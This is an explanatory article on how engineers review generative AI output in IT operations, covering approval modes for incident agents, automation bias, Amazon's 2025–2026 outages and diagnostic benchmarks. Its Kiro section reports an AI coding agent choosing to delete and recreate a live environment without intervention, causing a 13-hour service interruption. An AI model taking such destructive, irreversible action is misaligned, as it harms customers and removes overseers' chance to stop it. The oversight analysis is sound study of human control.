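# Human review of AI output in IT operations: where experienced judgement still outperforms generative tools

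## How AI output is reviewed in IT operations

IT operations is the work of keeping computer systems available and correct while people use them. The engineers who do it, often called site reliability engineers (SREs), change running systems and restore them when they fail. The two jobs overlap because changes can cause incidents, which are unplanned failures or degradations of a running service. At Google, new software and new configuration trigger most incidents, according to *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's SRE workbook.

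IT teams now use generative AI tools in both jobs. Some tools only produce text or code for a person to use. Others, called agents, work toward a goal by taking several steps on their own, such as running commands or editing files. A program called the harness feeds data to the model and carries out its actions. Where an agent could damage a live system, a common safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the AI system's output before it takes effect.

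### One change, from pull request to production

For example, a developer might want a web shop's price service to answer faster by keeping recent prices in memory. She edits the code and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change submitted for review before it is merged into the codebase. An automated system builds the software and runs tests. If the tests pass, a maintainer, who is responsible for the codebase and decides what goes into it, compares the old code with the new. He also looks for problems the tests don't cover, such as what happens if a price changes while the old one is still in memory, and considers whether the change belongs in the price service at all. He either asks for alterations or approves the change, which is merged once he approves it.

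AI can write a code change, write its tests, and comment on it as an automated reviewer. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes single pull requests that mix human scaffolding, generated code, generated tests and later human repairs. Jarmak also cites a March 2026 press report that agents at the payments company Stripe produced over 1,300 pull requests a week, with human review still in place. The report gave no measure of review depth or missed defects, so the figure indicates the load on reviewers but not quality. Generated tests also warrant some suspicion, because an agent that has misunderstood a task can write tests based on the same misunderstanding, and the code will pass them.

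Once approved, a change goes to production, the live system that customers use. Test environments never match production exactly and tests never cover every situation, so Google assumes that some defects will get through and releases changes gradually. A small part of the service, the canary, runs the new version for a limited time while the rest keeps the old one, and software compares the two. In the workbook's example, a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it receives. If it receives only 5% of the traffic, the overall failure rate is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%, instead of 20%. The canary therefore reduces the blast radius, which is how much of a system or how many users a failed change can affect. If the canary's error rate differs too much from the old version's, the release system can pause the release and roll the service back to the previous version, or it can alert a person to investigate.

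A canary detects only problems that affect the metrics engineers chose, and only while it runs. Performance defects typically appear only under heavy load, as Google points out, so a faulty release can look healthy in a quiet hour. A worse problem is that the price service can return an out-of-date price quickly and without an error, so error rate and response time would both look fine while the shop charged the wrong amount. Unless somebody had written a test for this, the maintainer's question in review was the best chance of catching it.

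### One incident, from alert to recovery

Suppose the change also fails to discard old prices, so memory slowly fills. Monitoring software reads the service's telemetry (the metrics, logs and traces the service records about itself) and alerts the on-call engineer, who must respond to incidents at that hour. She starts with triage, working out how many customers are affected, whether the problem is getting worse and whom else to wake. She then moves to diagnosis, the search for the root cause, which is the component or change that produces the symptoms.

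She can start repairs before she has a diagnosis, either by rolling back the latest release on suspicion or by following a runbook, a written or programmed procedure for handling a known kind of incident. Afterwards she has to confirm that the service has recovered. Jarmak points out that a restart that exits without an error has not succeeded if the service never becomes healthy. In the shop's case, the service would seem to have recovered for a while after a restart, because restarting empties the memory, but the leak would then start again. The team later writes a postmortem, an account of what went wrong and what should change.

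AI tools are now used at each of these stages. Carlesso (2026), in *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages*, walks through a simulated incident in which an agent assists from the first alert to the postmortem, with a human in the loop. The tool's maker produced this demonstration, so it should not count as a measurement. Google Cloud's *AI in SRE* describes agents that summarise the discussion during an incident, prepare handovers between engineers and draft postmortems. Other agents investigate problems and in some cases mitigate them on their own. Another system labels past incidents by risk so that agents can consult them before acting.

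Microsoft's incident agent for its Azure cloud can propose an action or carry it out itself, depending on its mode. Microsoft's *Run modes* gives a sample message from Review mode, in which the agent reports that a production service is slow because of high memory use, proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and shows Approve and Deny buttons. In Autonomous mode, the agent restarts the service and reports afterwards that memory is back to normal. According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, commands that only read data run immediately without approval, while those that modify something need approval in Review mode. The reviewer therefore judges an action at the end of an investigation she did not conduct. The agent can also send emails and post messages in Review mode without asking.

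The mode a team gets depends partly on defaults. In October 2025, Microsoft promised in *What's New in Azure SRE Agent* that, by default, the agent would never modify Azure resources without explicit human approval. The run-modes page lists Review as the general default but Autonomous as the default for an incident response plan, which contains the instructions for handling a type of incident. The same page recommends Review for production incidents. A team that writes a plan for production incidents and doesn't change the setting could therefore be running the agent in Autonomous mode, against Microsoft's advice.

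### Approving, watching and auditing

People use "oversight" for several arrangements that work quite differently. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort them by what a person's contribution causes. When a system requires approval, it produces no output without the person, whereas a system that she only monitors carries on unless she stops it. If she is away from her desk, an agent that needs approval waits, but one that gives her two minutes to object restarts the database. Only the approval requirement is a human in the loop; Baum and Laux call the monitoring arrangement "human on the loop".

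Auditing afterwards gives even less control over the actions being reviewed. An engineer who reads last week's log can change the agent's settings, and so its future behaviour, but can't prevent restarts that have already happened. A delayed review can still stop a change if it comes before the change takes effect, as when a team holds a day's proposed changes and reviews them in one batch. Baum and Laux add limits that people set in advance, such as a rule that an agent may never delete a database. These limits can work even when the agent acts too fast for anyone to intervene. In a single week, one engineer may approve restarts, watch a canary, read the logs and revise the permissions.

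Each approval takes someone's attention, so companies look for ways to require fewer of them. Google's *AI in SRE* describes agents that need human approval to act at first and gain autonomy step by step, with a risk check on each proposed action. The check takes account of circumstances, since taking a group of servers out of service may be harmless on an ordinary afternoon but dangerous during a regional peak. Microsoft suggests that a team watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, then switch to Autonomous for the patterns the team consistently approves.

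The weakness in that advice is that consistent approval depends on the reviewer as well as the agent. Jarmak warns that reviewers with a long queue may approve familiar actions with little scrutiny. If rollbacks rose along with the approval rate, that would be a reason to withhold autonomy. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also distinguishes involvement from effective oversight, since a user can keep reviewing and approving an agent's actions while paying only superficial attention to the details that need judgement. The approval gate itself can also be defective. Jarmak audited a self-built approval queue and found that some scripts would continue if a required component was missing, so an action could go ahead without the person the design seemed to require.

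### Automation bias

Part of this problem is automation bias, a term psychologists used long before generative AI. It is the tendency to rely on an automated aid with too little checking of one's own. This can lead people to accept incorrect output or miss problems the aid does not flag. The research began in fields such as aviation and healthcare, which relied on automated tools early. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues, who describe people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

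An error of commission is acting on wrong advice from an automated aid. In the memory incident, the agent proposes a restart, and the on-call engineer presses Approve without opening the next browser tab. A graph there shows memory climbing steadily since yesterday's release, which points to a rollback. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on several years of such research, Skitka defines the error to include both failing to check the advice against other information and following it despite having seen contrary information.

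An error of omission is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. In the earlier pull request example, an AI reviewer correctly flags a misspelt variable and a missing test but not the out-of-date prices. The maintainer addresses the two comments and merges, missing the prices because he relied on the comments instead of reading the code himself.

Requiring reviewers to verify every claim in the tool's output would help against errors of commission but do little about omissions, because an omission leaves no claim to verify. An approval prompt has the same limit, since it appears only when the agent proposes something. A missed defect is also not by itself evidence of automation bias, because maintainers overlooked defects long before they had AI reviewers. To show the bias, an experimenter needs to compare reviewers who used the aid with people who did the same task without it.

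### What automation leaves to people

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) presents the best-known argument about why supervising a machine is hard, drawn from process plants. It describes a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and tries to remove him, automating whatever tasks he can work out how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection, and must now also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

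By removing the easy parts of an operator's job, automation can make the difficult parts harder. Operators who take over from an automatic system need skills that are likely to have faded. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and knowledge of the plant comes to mind readily only if operators draw on it often. That knowledge develops only through practice with feedback, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to find this out, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. The fault is also probably unusual, since the automatic system couldn't handle it, so the operator ought to be more skilled than average.

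Bainbridge argued that people are also poorly suited to monitoring. Even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators write a log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. She called it an impossible task for an operator to judge the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better than he does. She also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would lack. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

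*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the argument to people who supervise AI agents and summarizes it as "Oversight degrades the overseer." The extension is plausible, but Jarmak is right to class it as analogy rather than measurement. It fits an on-call engineer woken by an alert at three in the morning, who lacks a current picture of the system in just the way Bainbridge described. It fits a maintainer reviewing a pull request less well because, unlike someone watching a quiet dial, the maintainer gets new material with each request and usually has time to read it. Bainbridge herself thought people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. Her argument that the supervisor's task is impossible also assumes that the machine decides better than the supervisor, which is an open question for generative tools.

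### Two questions for every case

Whether a tool's output is worse than an experienced engineer's is a separate question from whether that engineer would notice when the output is wrong. An engineer who can do the job better than the tool may still miss its mistakes.

Having an engineer review a tool's diagnoses can produce worse results than having her diagnose the incidents herself. Suppose that, working alone, she finds the root cause in 90 of 100 incidents and the tool finds it in 70. If the tool diagnoses and she approves, she receives 30 wrong diagnoses. If she corrects none of them, the company gets 20 fewer correct diagnoses than if she had worked alone. Even if she never overturns a correct diagnosis, she must correct 20 of the 30 wrong ones to match her own result, and whether she would do so cannot be predicted from her success rate at diagnosing alone.

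In one of the 30, the tool might attribute failed orders to a slow database and attach an accurate graph of slow queries. The real cause is the previous day's release, which repeats every failed request and so floods the database. Without the report, the engineer would have listed recent releases within minutes. Instead, she checks the graph, finds it correct and approves a database restart. Baum and Laux distinguish judgement that a person forms independently of a system from judgement that she forms through it, and they note that people in identical approving roles can differ in which kind they exercise.

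An automated aid can also improve people's overall performance while making them more likely to miss problems it fails to flag. In an experiment by Skitka with 80 students on simulated flight tasks, those with an aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without one. But of the six events the aid failed to flag, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for those without it.

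Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. If an agent resolves four in ten benchmark incidents, it fails often, but that result can't show whether engineers would do better or worse unless they attempt the same incidents with the same telemetry and in the same amount of time. Testing whether engineers notice the failures requires giving them a mix of the agent's right and wrong answers and counting how many wrong ones they accept.

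## The Amazon outages and the dispute over senior sign-off

In 2026, two episodes at Amazon became common examples of the risks of relying on AI tools to change live systems. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other businesses, let an AI agent change a running service, and customers could not use it for 13 hours. In March 2026, Amazon's online shop had several outages within a week, one after an engineer followed wrong advice from an AI tool.

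Reports often conflate the December interruption at AWS with the outages in Amazon's shop. The AI-generated summary in *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public register of AI incidents, attributes outages in both the shop and AWS to code changes made with generative AI. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* describes the December interruption as 13 hours of downtime for AWS as a whole, although it affected a single cost-reporting tool. The episodes need separate treatment because an agent that deletes something calls for different checks from an engineer who acts on bad advice. Amazon's postmortem of the December event is internal, so outsiders rely on unnamed employees, leaked documents and the company's public replies.

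### The Kiro interruption

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025. The Financial Times reported on the December interruption in February 2026, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays that report in detail. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro to carry out changes, and that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is the collection of servers, settings and connections that a service runs on, so deleting it makes the service unavailable until the replacement is ready.

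Amazon replied in a public statement that the event was extremely limited. The company said it affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. AWS confirmed in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* that the region was one of two in mainland China. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objects to the comparison with 39 regions. He says the tool went down for the whole Chinese partition, which is separate from the rest of AWS.

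The main disagreement is about the cause. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job). An AWS spokesperson told the trade publication The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require for the changes.

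These accounts are compatible. The outage happened because the role allowed Kiro to delete the environment and Kiro chose that repair; both were necessary. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have chosen to. Brent Ellis, an analyst quoted by Tech Brew, argues that human operators act with an understanding of the whole environment, whereas an AI system uses whatever it can reach to achieve its goal. That is plausible, but nobody gave engineers the same fault and role, so the case shows a weakness in the agent without showing that a person would have done better. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Checking that would require failure rates for changes made with and without those tools, and Amazon's public statements contain none.

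AWS added that Kiro requests authorization before any action by default, and that users configure what it may do. So in December, either the engineer had let Kiro act without asking, or Kiro asked and the engineer approved the deletion. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests the first. If so, nobody reviewed the deletion beforehand, and the outage doesn't show how well reviewers catch dangerous commands.

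The same employee said there had been at least two outages, which were "small but entirely foreseeable", and others linked the second to Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant for programmers. Amazon called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* reports that a spokesperson then said the second event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. The company was therefore disputing where the event took place, but someone who read only its public statement could easily conclude that it had never happened.

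### The March outages

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Amazon's online shop had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. The longest one described, on Thursday 5 March, lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts. Amazon blamed a code deployment at the time. The following Tuesday, the retail technology group discussed the outages at its weekly operations meeting. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shop's infrastructure, had told staff that the site's availability had "not been good recently".

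The briefing note for that meeting started the public argument. It described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to the Financial Times as cited in *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). It also referred to generative AI tools whose safeguards were "not yet fully established", a phrase that appears in Tom's Hardware's *Amazon calls engineers to address issues caused by use of AI tools*. Somebody removed the reference to AI before the meeting. Roytburg credits the Financial Times with seeing both versions, while Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, credits CNBC with reporting the deletion. The deletion is hard to interpret, since an editor might remove a claim because it is embarrassing or because it is wrong.

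Amazon responded in a second public statement that the incidents were unrelated and did not involve AWS. It said that only one involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. It added that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its initial claims.

Amazon's count and the briefing note can both be accurate. Amazon counted incidents from a single week, whereas the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. If the shop had twelve serious incidents in that longer period, for instance, and AI tools played a part in four, there could be a trend worth raising even if only one of the four fell in the March week. The categories also differ, since a change that an engineer writes by hand on an AI tool's advice is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code. Without the number of incidents behind the word "trend", outsiders can't tell how large the AI share was.

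The most specific figures come from internal documents that Business Insider obtained and the Indian broadcaster NDTV summarised. On 2 March, customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon's AI assistant Q was part of the trigger. In the outage on 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders, about fifty times as many. That outage followed a production change deployed without formal documentation and approval, and NDTV mentions no AI tool in connection with it.

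### The reported sign-off rule

According to the Financial Times, Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Rogelberg and said in a public statement that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Some publications nevertheless present the rule as fact. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, for example, describes additional senior-engineer reviews as Amazon's response to the outages.

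Amazon did tighten review in some form, if the leaked documents are right. NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, whose failure directly affects shoppers. Engineers changing these systems must record the change in an internal documentation and approval tool, use an automated system that applies the company's central reliability rules, and get two people to review their work. Treadwell called this "controlled friction" and promised more durable safeguards later, using both AI agents and fixed rules that give the same result every time.

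Under the reset, the system being changed determines how much review is required. A change to the checkout page needs two reviewers whether a junior engineer makes it with an AI tool or a senior engineer writes it by hand. Amazon could therefore require more review of many AI-assisted changes and still truthfully deny having made a rule about AI. One version of its denial is also narrower than the others. In Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, the company denies that junior and mid-level engineers need senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change, which would leave room for a rule covering some of them.

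The contents of Treadwell's email remain unclear. He may have announced a plan that Amazon dropped before it took effect, or the Financial Times may have misread a general call for more review. Because the newspaper reported the sign-off rule and Amazon denied it, the rule is not a reliable example of a policy that a large company has tried.

### Wrong advice from an outdated page

Amazon ties only one of the March incidents to an AI tool. It says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, but its statement leaves out what the advice was, what the engineer changed and how experienced the engineer was. This may be the incident of 2 March, since the leaked documents link that one to Q, but neither Amazon nor NDTV makes the connection.

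The engineer committed an error of commission by following the advice. It is less certain that automation bias was the cause, because the engineer may have checked the tool's answer. The mistake came from a wiki page, so anyone who checked the answer against the wiki could have found the same mistake there. A useful check would have needed a source independent of the wiki, such as the current state of the system or a colleague who had recently worked on it.

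An invented example shows why code review would be a poor defence. Suppose a wiki page states that engineers can restart the delivery-estimate service at any time because a standby copy takes over, but another team removed the standby last year and nobody updated the page. An engineer asks the AI tool whether a restart is safe, gets a confident yes and restarts the service, and the shop begins to show wrong delivery times. There is no pull request for a maintainer to review.

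Now suppose the engineer makes the change through a pull request, by editing a setting to schedule a nightly restart. The maintainer sees a valid one-line edit that matches its description. The tests pass because they check that the restart happens on schedule but don't check whether the standby exists. The mistake is a false belief about the running system, and comparing the old and new settings doesn't reveal it. A maintainer who looks up the same page or asks the same tool will probably be reassured.

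The maintainer might still catch the problem by remembering that the standby is gone. The case's best argument for asking experienced staff is that they often know things about a system that nobody has written down. But that knowledge can be out of date. A senior engineer who last worked on the service two years ago would remember the standby and might approve the restart with more confidence than a newcomer. Old documentation also misled engineers before they had AI tools. The Amazon case includes no comparison with an engineer who read the wiki directly, so it can't show that the tool made the mistake more likely.

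The tool could have made the incident more likely by leaving out warning signs. A wiki page may show the date of its last edit, the name of someone who has since left the company, or a comment saying that the instructions no longer apply. A short answer from an AI tool can omit all of these. Wharton's article goes beyond what Amazon disclosed when it calls the incident a "wiki hallucination" and attributes it to language models' inability to reason about cause and effect. A hallucination is usually a claim with no basis in any source, but this tool relied on a source that was out of date. The article's suggestion that companies make agents cite up-to-date sources is more useful. An engineer who sees that an answer is based on a four-year-old page has a reason to check the live system first.

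Amazon maintained that the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than they should have. This explanation counts only one of two causes. The bad advice led to the engineer's action, and missing limits let that action do so much damage. Quinn similarly writes that there were too few safeguards to stop one person's bad information from causing a broad failure. He also grants that AI coding tools are not uniquely dangerous and that every large company has bad weeks.

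### Which safeguards would have helped

The table compares the effect of three measures on the December interruption, the wiki incident and the outage of 5 March. The entries are inferences from the published accounts, because Amazon has not released enough detail to confirm them.

| Failure | Senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | Peer review for production access | Narrower permissions |
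|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro interruption, December 2025 | Only if the rule covered the engineer and the senior colleague saw the planned deletion | Likely, if the peer had to approve the deletion itself | Yes, if the role could not delete the environment |
| Wrong advice from the wiki, March 2026 | Only if the engineer disclosed the AI advice and the senior colleague knew better | Only if the peer knew the advice was out of date | Would not correct the advice, but could limit the damage |
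| Outage of 5 March 2026 | No, unless an AI tool was involved | Yes, if nobody could deploy without it | Yes, if the role could not deploy outside the approval process |

Senior sign-off, in the form the Financial Times reported, has the narrowest reach. It depends on someone labelling the change as AI-assisted, which is easy when an agent writes the code but much harder when an engineer has only asked for advice, because advice leaves no trace in the code. It also depends on when the senior engineer is asked. Kiro settled on its plan while it was working, so a senior engineer who signed off on the task "fix the problem in Cost Explorer" would have approved the deletion before anyone had seen it. Tying scrutiny to the author's rank could also encourage reviewers to check senior colleagues' work less carefully, a bias discussed later with the experiments on code review.

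After the December interruption, AWS introduced what Amazon called "mandatory peer review for production access", along with other safeguards. The Stack pointed out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether it meant production access for an agent. The phrase could mean that a colleague approves an engineer's access to the live system. Kiro would then inherit that access when the engineer started it, and the colleague would never see the deletion. It could also mean that a colleague must approve each change before it takes effect. The colleague would then be reviewing the agent's own actions, and a proposal to delete a production environment would be hard to overlook.

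The Financial Times's sources said that a second person's approval was normally required, but that the engineers using AI tools had not needed it. By their account, AWS was closing an exception. The new safeguards are more compatible with Amazon's claim that the December interruption was simply user error than The Decoder's article suggests, because reviewing a colleague's access is a sensible response to a misconfigured role. But the safeguards weaken the idea that only the individual engineer was at fault, since a required second approval could have stopped the error.

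One anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people had become so reliant on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". This is one person's impression, but it suggests how two reviewers could approve a change without either of them reading it. Quinn adds that Amazon was laying off the people it would need as reviewers. Roytburg puts the cuts at about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. The October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, though, so the totals don't measure how many reviewers the company lost.

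Narrower permissions work even when nobody is paying attention. If the agent's role can't delete the environment, the command fails whatever the agent's reason. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) quotes Kashif Nazir, an architect at the software company Cloudhouse, who was more worried about agents with permissions "no one properly thought through" than about insecure AI-written code. The December case supports his concern, since even Amazon attributed it to a role that allowed too much. One remedy would be to give an agent its own role instead of the engineer's. But an agent sent to repair an environment may need to replace parts of it, so a role strict enough to be safe may also prevent the repair.

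Restricting permissions would have helped less in the wiki incident, because the engineer probably had a legitimate reason to be working on the system and needed the access. Trying the change on a canary first would have helped more, since the wrong advice would have affected fewer customers.

The outage of 5 March suggests a different weakness. A change reached production without going through Amazon's existing process for documenting and approving changes. Deployment software that refuses any change without a recorded approval would have helped, whether or not an AI tool was involved. Another rule about who must sign would not have helped if engineers could bypass it too.

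### Changes at Amazon after March

Amazon had been pressing its engineers to use AI tools before either episode. In November 2025, a few weeks before the Kiro interruption, Treadwell co-signed a memo steering staff toward Kiro (The Star, *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows*, 2025). The company also reportedly wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week (Jacobs, *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*). An engineer can meet that target without checking anything the tool produces. By November 2026, Amazon had revised its role guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use (Bishop, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, 2026). The change removes one incentive to use AI for its own sake, but it doesn't require anyone to review more carefully.

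The team that runs Kiro's own servers has given an agent a more limited job. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when responses from an AI model were stalling partway through. Within 14 minutes the agent had attached a diagnosis to the ticket, with its evidence, the explanations it had ruled out and a recommended next step. The on-call engineer read it and decided what to do. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data, and the team can put the rest behind a gate.

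This is a company's description of its own product, so it is weak evidence that the diagnoses are right. The division of work does address the December failure, because an agent limited to reading can't delete an environment, but it offers less protection against what happened in March. The agent draws on years of runbooks, alarm wikis and notes from past incidents. If one of those documents is out of date, the on-call engineer may receive a well-argued recommendation based on it in the middle of the night.

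## Diagnosing a single fault

The Kiro team's agent delivered its diagnosis within 14 minutes, but speed helps the on-call engineer only if the diagnosis is right. Researchers measure accuracy with benchmarks, sets of tasks with known answers. Three benchmarks from 2026 cover reading graphs, naming the faulty component and collecting the evidence for a cause. Only the graph-reading benchmark includes human scores.

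### Reading graphs from real incidents

Engineers investigate an incident largely by asking questions about graphs of telemetry. Datadog, a monitoring software vendor, gives the example "When did latency start increasing?" (latency is the time a system takes to respond). *ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) has 750 multiple-choice questions on graphs from 63 incidents in Datadog's own systems. Engineers had discussed those graphs in chat while working on the incidents. An AI model with access to the chat proposed the answers, and the researchers checked and corrected them. The models under test get the graphs and a short description of what they measure, but not the chat.

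The questions come in three tiers:

- **Tier I: is anything wrong?** A graph might show the number of unavailable copies of a program climbing from 0 to about 30. The answer is yes or no.
- **Tier II: what are the properties of the anomaly?** These questions concern when it began or ended, how large it was, which lines it affected and what type it was. In one graph, a database's read and write activity rises after about 16:30 and stays higher. GPT-4.1 answered that there was no anomaly because the lines looked noisy throughout.
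- **Tier III: how do two graphs relate?** One pair shows how full a queue is and how many copies of a program are running. Gemini 3 Pro saw the copies disappear before the queue was completely full and concluded that their loss had filled it. In fact the queue had started filling first. The system had responded by starting more copies, and the growing load then crashed them.

Gemini read the lines in that last example correctly but didn't apply what engineers know about how such systems respond to load. An engineer who accepted its answer would investigate why the copies crashed, when she should be looking for the source of the load.

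GPT-5 answered 62.7% of the questions correctly. Two experts in observability, the practice of understanding a system from its telemetry, averaged 72.7%, and two people without that expertise averaged 69.7%. All four were Datadog researchers who work with this type of data, so even the non-specialists were not typical users. The three-point gap between the groups is about six of the 188 questions each person answered, which is too few to show that specialist knowledge helped. The specialists were better at judging whether anything was wrong (89.3% against 80.4%), but the two groups scored about the same on Tier III (71.4% for specialists and 72.0% for non-specialists).

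The ten-point gap between GPT-5 and the experts is also smaller than it looks, because GPT-5's score covers all 750 questions and the human scores cover a sample of 188. On that sample, GPT-5 made 58 mistakes and got about 69% right, less than four points behind the experts and about level with the non-specialists.

Three later models did no better on the full set. GPT-5.4 scored 61.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 58.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 54.8%. An experimental model the researchers trained for this kind of question reached 63.9%. The paper has no scores for the GPT-6 generation, so its results may understate what current models can do.

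Tier I is a weak test of both people and models. Someone who answered yes to every question would get 84.7% right, more than GPT-5's 82.0%, because most of the graphs engineers had shared showed a problem. The questions therefore don't measure how often a tool would raise a false alarm when monitoring a healthy system.

The human scores may understate how well an on-call engineer can diagnose faults in her own service. The researchers suspect that some of the experts' mistakes came from a tedious task and a non-interactive interface. They had also removed identifying details from the descriptions, so the experts could make little use of system-specific knowledge, which the Amazon wiki case suggested can matter a great deal.

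### The 87.2% ceiling

People and models often got different questions wrong. Both experts missed 23 questions, and GPT-5 got 11 of those right. At least one expert was right on 46 of the 58 questions that GPT-5 missed. On one of those, GPT-5 described a line as flat and normal and missed gaps where a system failure had interrupted the data. On another question, one expert judged two spikes to be related although they were five days apart.

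Xie and colleagues use this difference to calculate a score of 87.2% for a "model-expert oracle". For each question they take the model's answer and the answer of one expert, who never saw the model's, and count the question as correct if either is right. This assumes a judge who always knows which answer to pick. The score is therefore an upper limit on what the two could achieve together, and no team of a person and a model has reached it.

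The ceiling leaves out the hard part of working with a model, which is choosing between two answers. Of the 188 questions, an average expert gets about 137 right, GPT-5 gets 130 and the oracle gets 164. It follows that:

| Who is right | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 103 |
| Only the expert | 34 |
| Only GPT-5 | 27 |
| Neither | 24 |

On 61 questions exactly one of them is right. An expert who always keeps her own answer scores 137. If she tosses a coin on those 61 questions, she scores about 134, slightly worse than if she had ignored the model. To gain anything from the model, she has to choose correctly on more than 34 of the 61, or 56%. Nobody tested whether she would. (The paper names GPT-5 as the oracle's model in one place and the researchers' own model in another, but the two made almost the same number of mistakes on the sample, so the arithmetic hardly changes.)

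A second expert would raise the maximum possible score just as much. The two experts were both wrong on only 23 of the 188 questions, so a perfect judge choosing between their answers would score 165, or 87.8%. The oracle's score therefore reflects the value of a second opinion from a person or model that makes different mistakes. The model's practical advantage is that it is available when the second expert is asleep.

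### Naming the faulty component

Large online services usually consist of many small programs, called microservices, that send requests to one another. When one of them fails, errors appear in others, so the service with the most errors may not be the one at fault. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 90 such failures from eight public datasets into a benchmark called RCAtlas. Most of the faults were introduced deliberately, by researchers or in drills, so the datasets' creators know the root cause. The root cause may be a service, a pod (one running copy of a service) or a node (a machine that pods run on).

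Each method returns a ranked list of suspects. The main measure, PR@1, is the share of cases in which the first suspect is a root cause:

PR@1 = (cases with a correct first answer) / (all cases)

A method that ranks the true cause first in 63 of the 90 cases scores 70%. If it ranks the true cause second, or gives no answer, it scores zero for that case. Naming one pod of a faulty service counts as correct if the dataset identifies causes only by service. Random guessing scores 5.5%. The measure is strict, but it suits incident work because an engineer is likely to investigate the top-ranked cause first.

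Bi and colleagues compared two approaches to building a diagnostic tool. Simple harnesses leave the investigation to the model, while hand-crafted agents follow a design that researchers made for diagnosis. One simple harness, called one-shot, puts selected telemetry into a single request. Another lets the model query the data in SQL, a database language. The third is OpenAI's Codex, a general coding agent that writes its own analysis programs. The hand-crafted agents use written procedures, fixed stages or several models in assigned roles that vote on the answer.

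| PR@1, % | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 68.9 | not run | 85.6 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| SQL agent | 68.5 | 71.1 | 78.9 | 84.1 | not run |
| One-shot | 60.4 | 60.0 | 75.6 | 74.4 | 82.2 |
| Best hand-crafted agent | 54.4 | 46.7 | 63.3 | not run | not run |

The simple harnesses averaged 65 to 77% across the three mid-tier models (Luna, Haiku and Flash), while the hand-crafted agents averaged 16 to 53%. Older statistical methods that use no language model scored 6 to 39%. The simple harnesses scored 74 to 87% on the stronger group of Flash, Sol and Astra. Flash is in both groups because the researchers chose it as a mid-tier model but its scores matched the stronger models' scores. They ran no hand-crafted agent on Sol or Astra, so the comparison between the two approaches holds only for mid-tier models.

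The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the hand-crafted agents. Bi and colleagues had to rebuild three of the five from their published descriptions. One of these, Flow-of-Action, normally receives an alert that states the type of fault, which it uses to choose a procedure. They withheld the type because it would have revealed too much, and with Luna the agent used the same generic procedure in 69 of the 90 cases. But an engineer's alert may not state the type of fault either, and an agent that depends on it will be weakest when the fault is unfamiliar.

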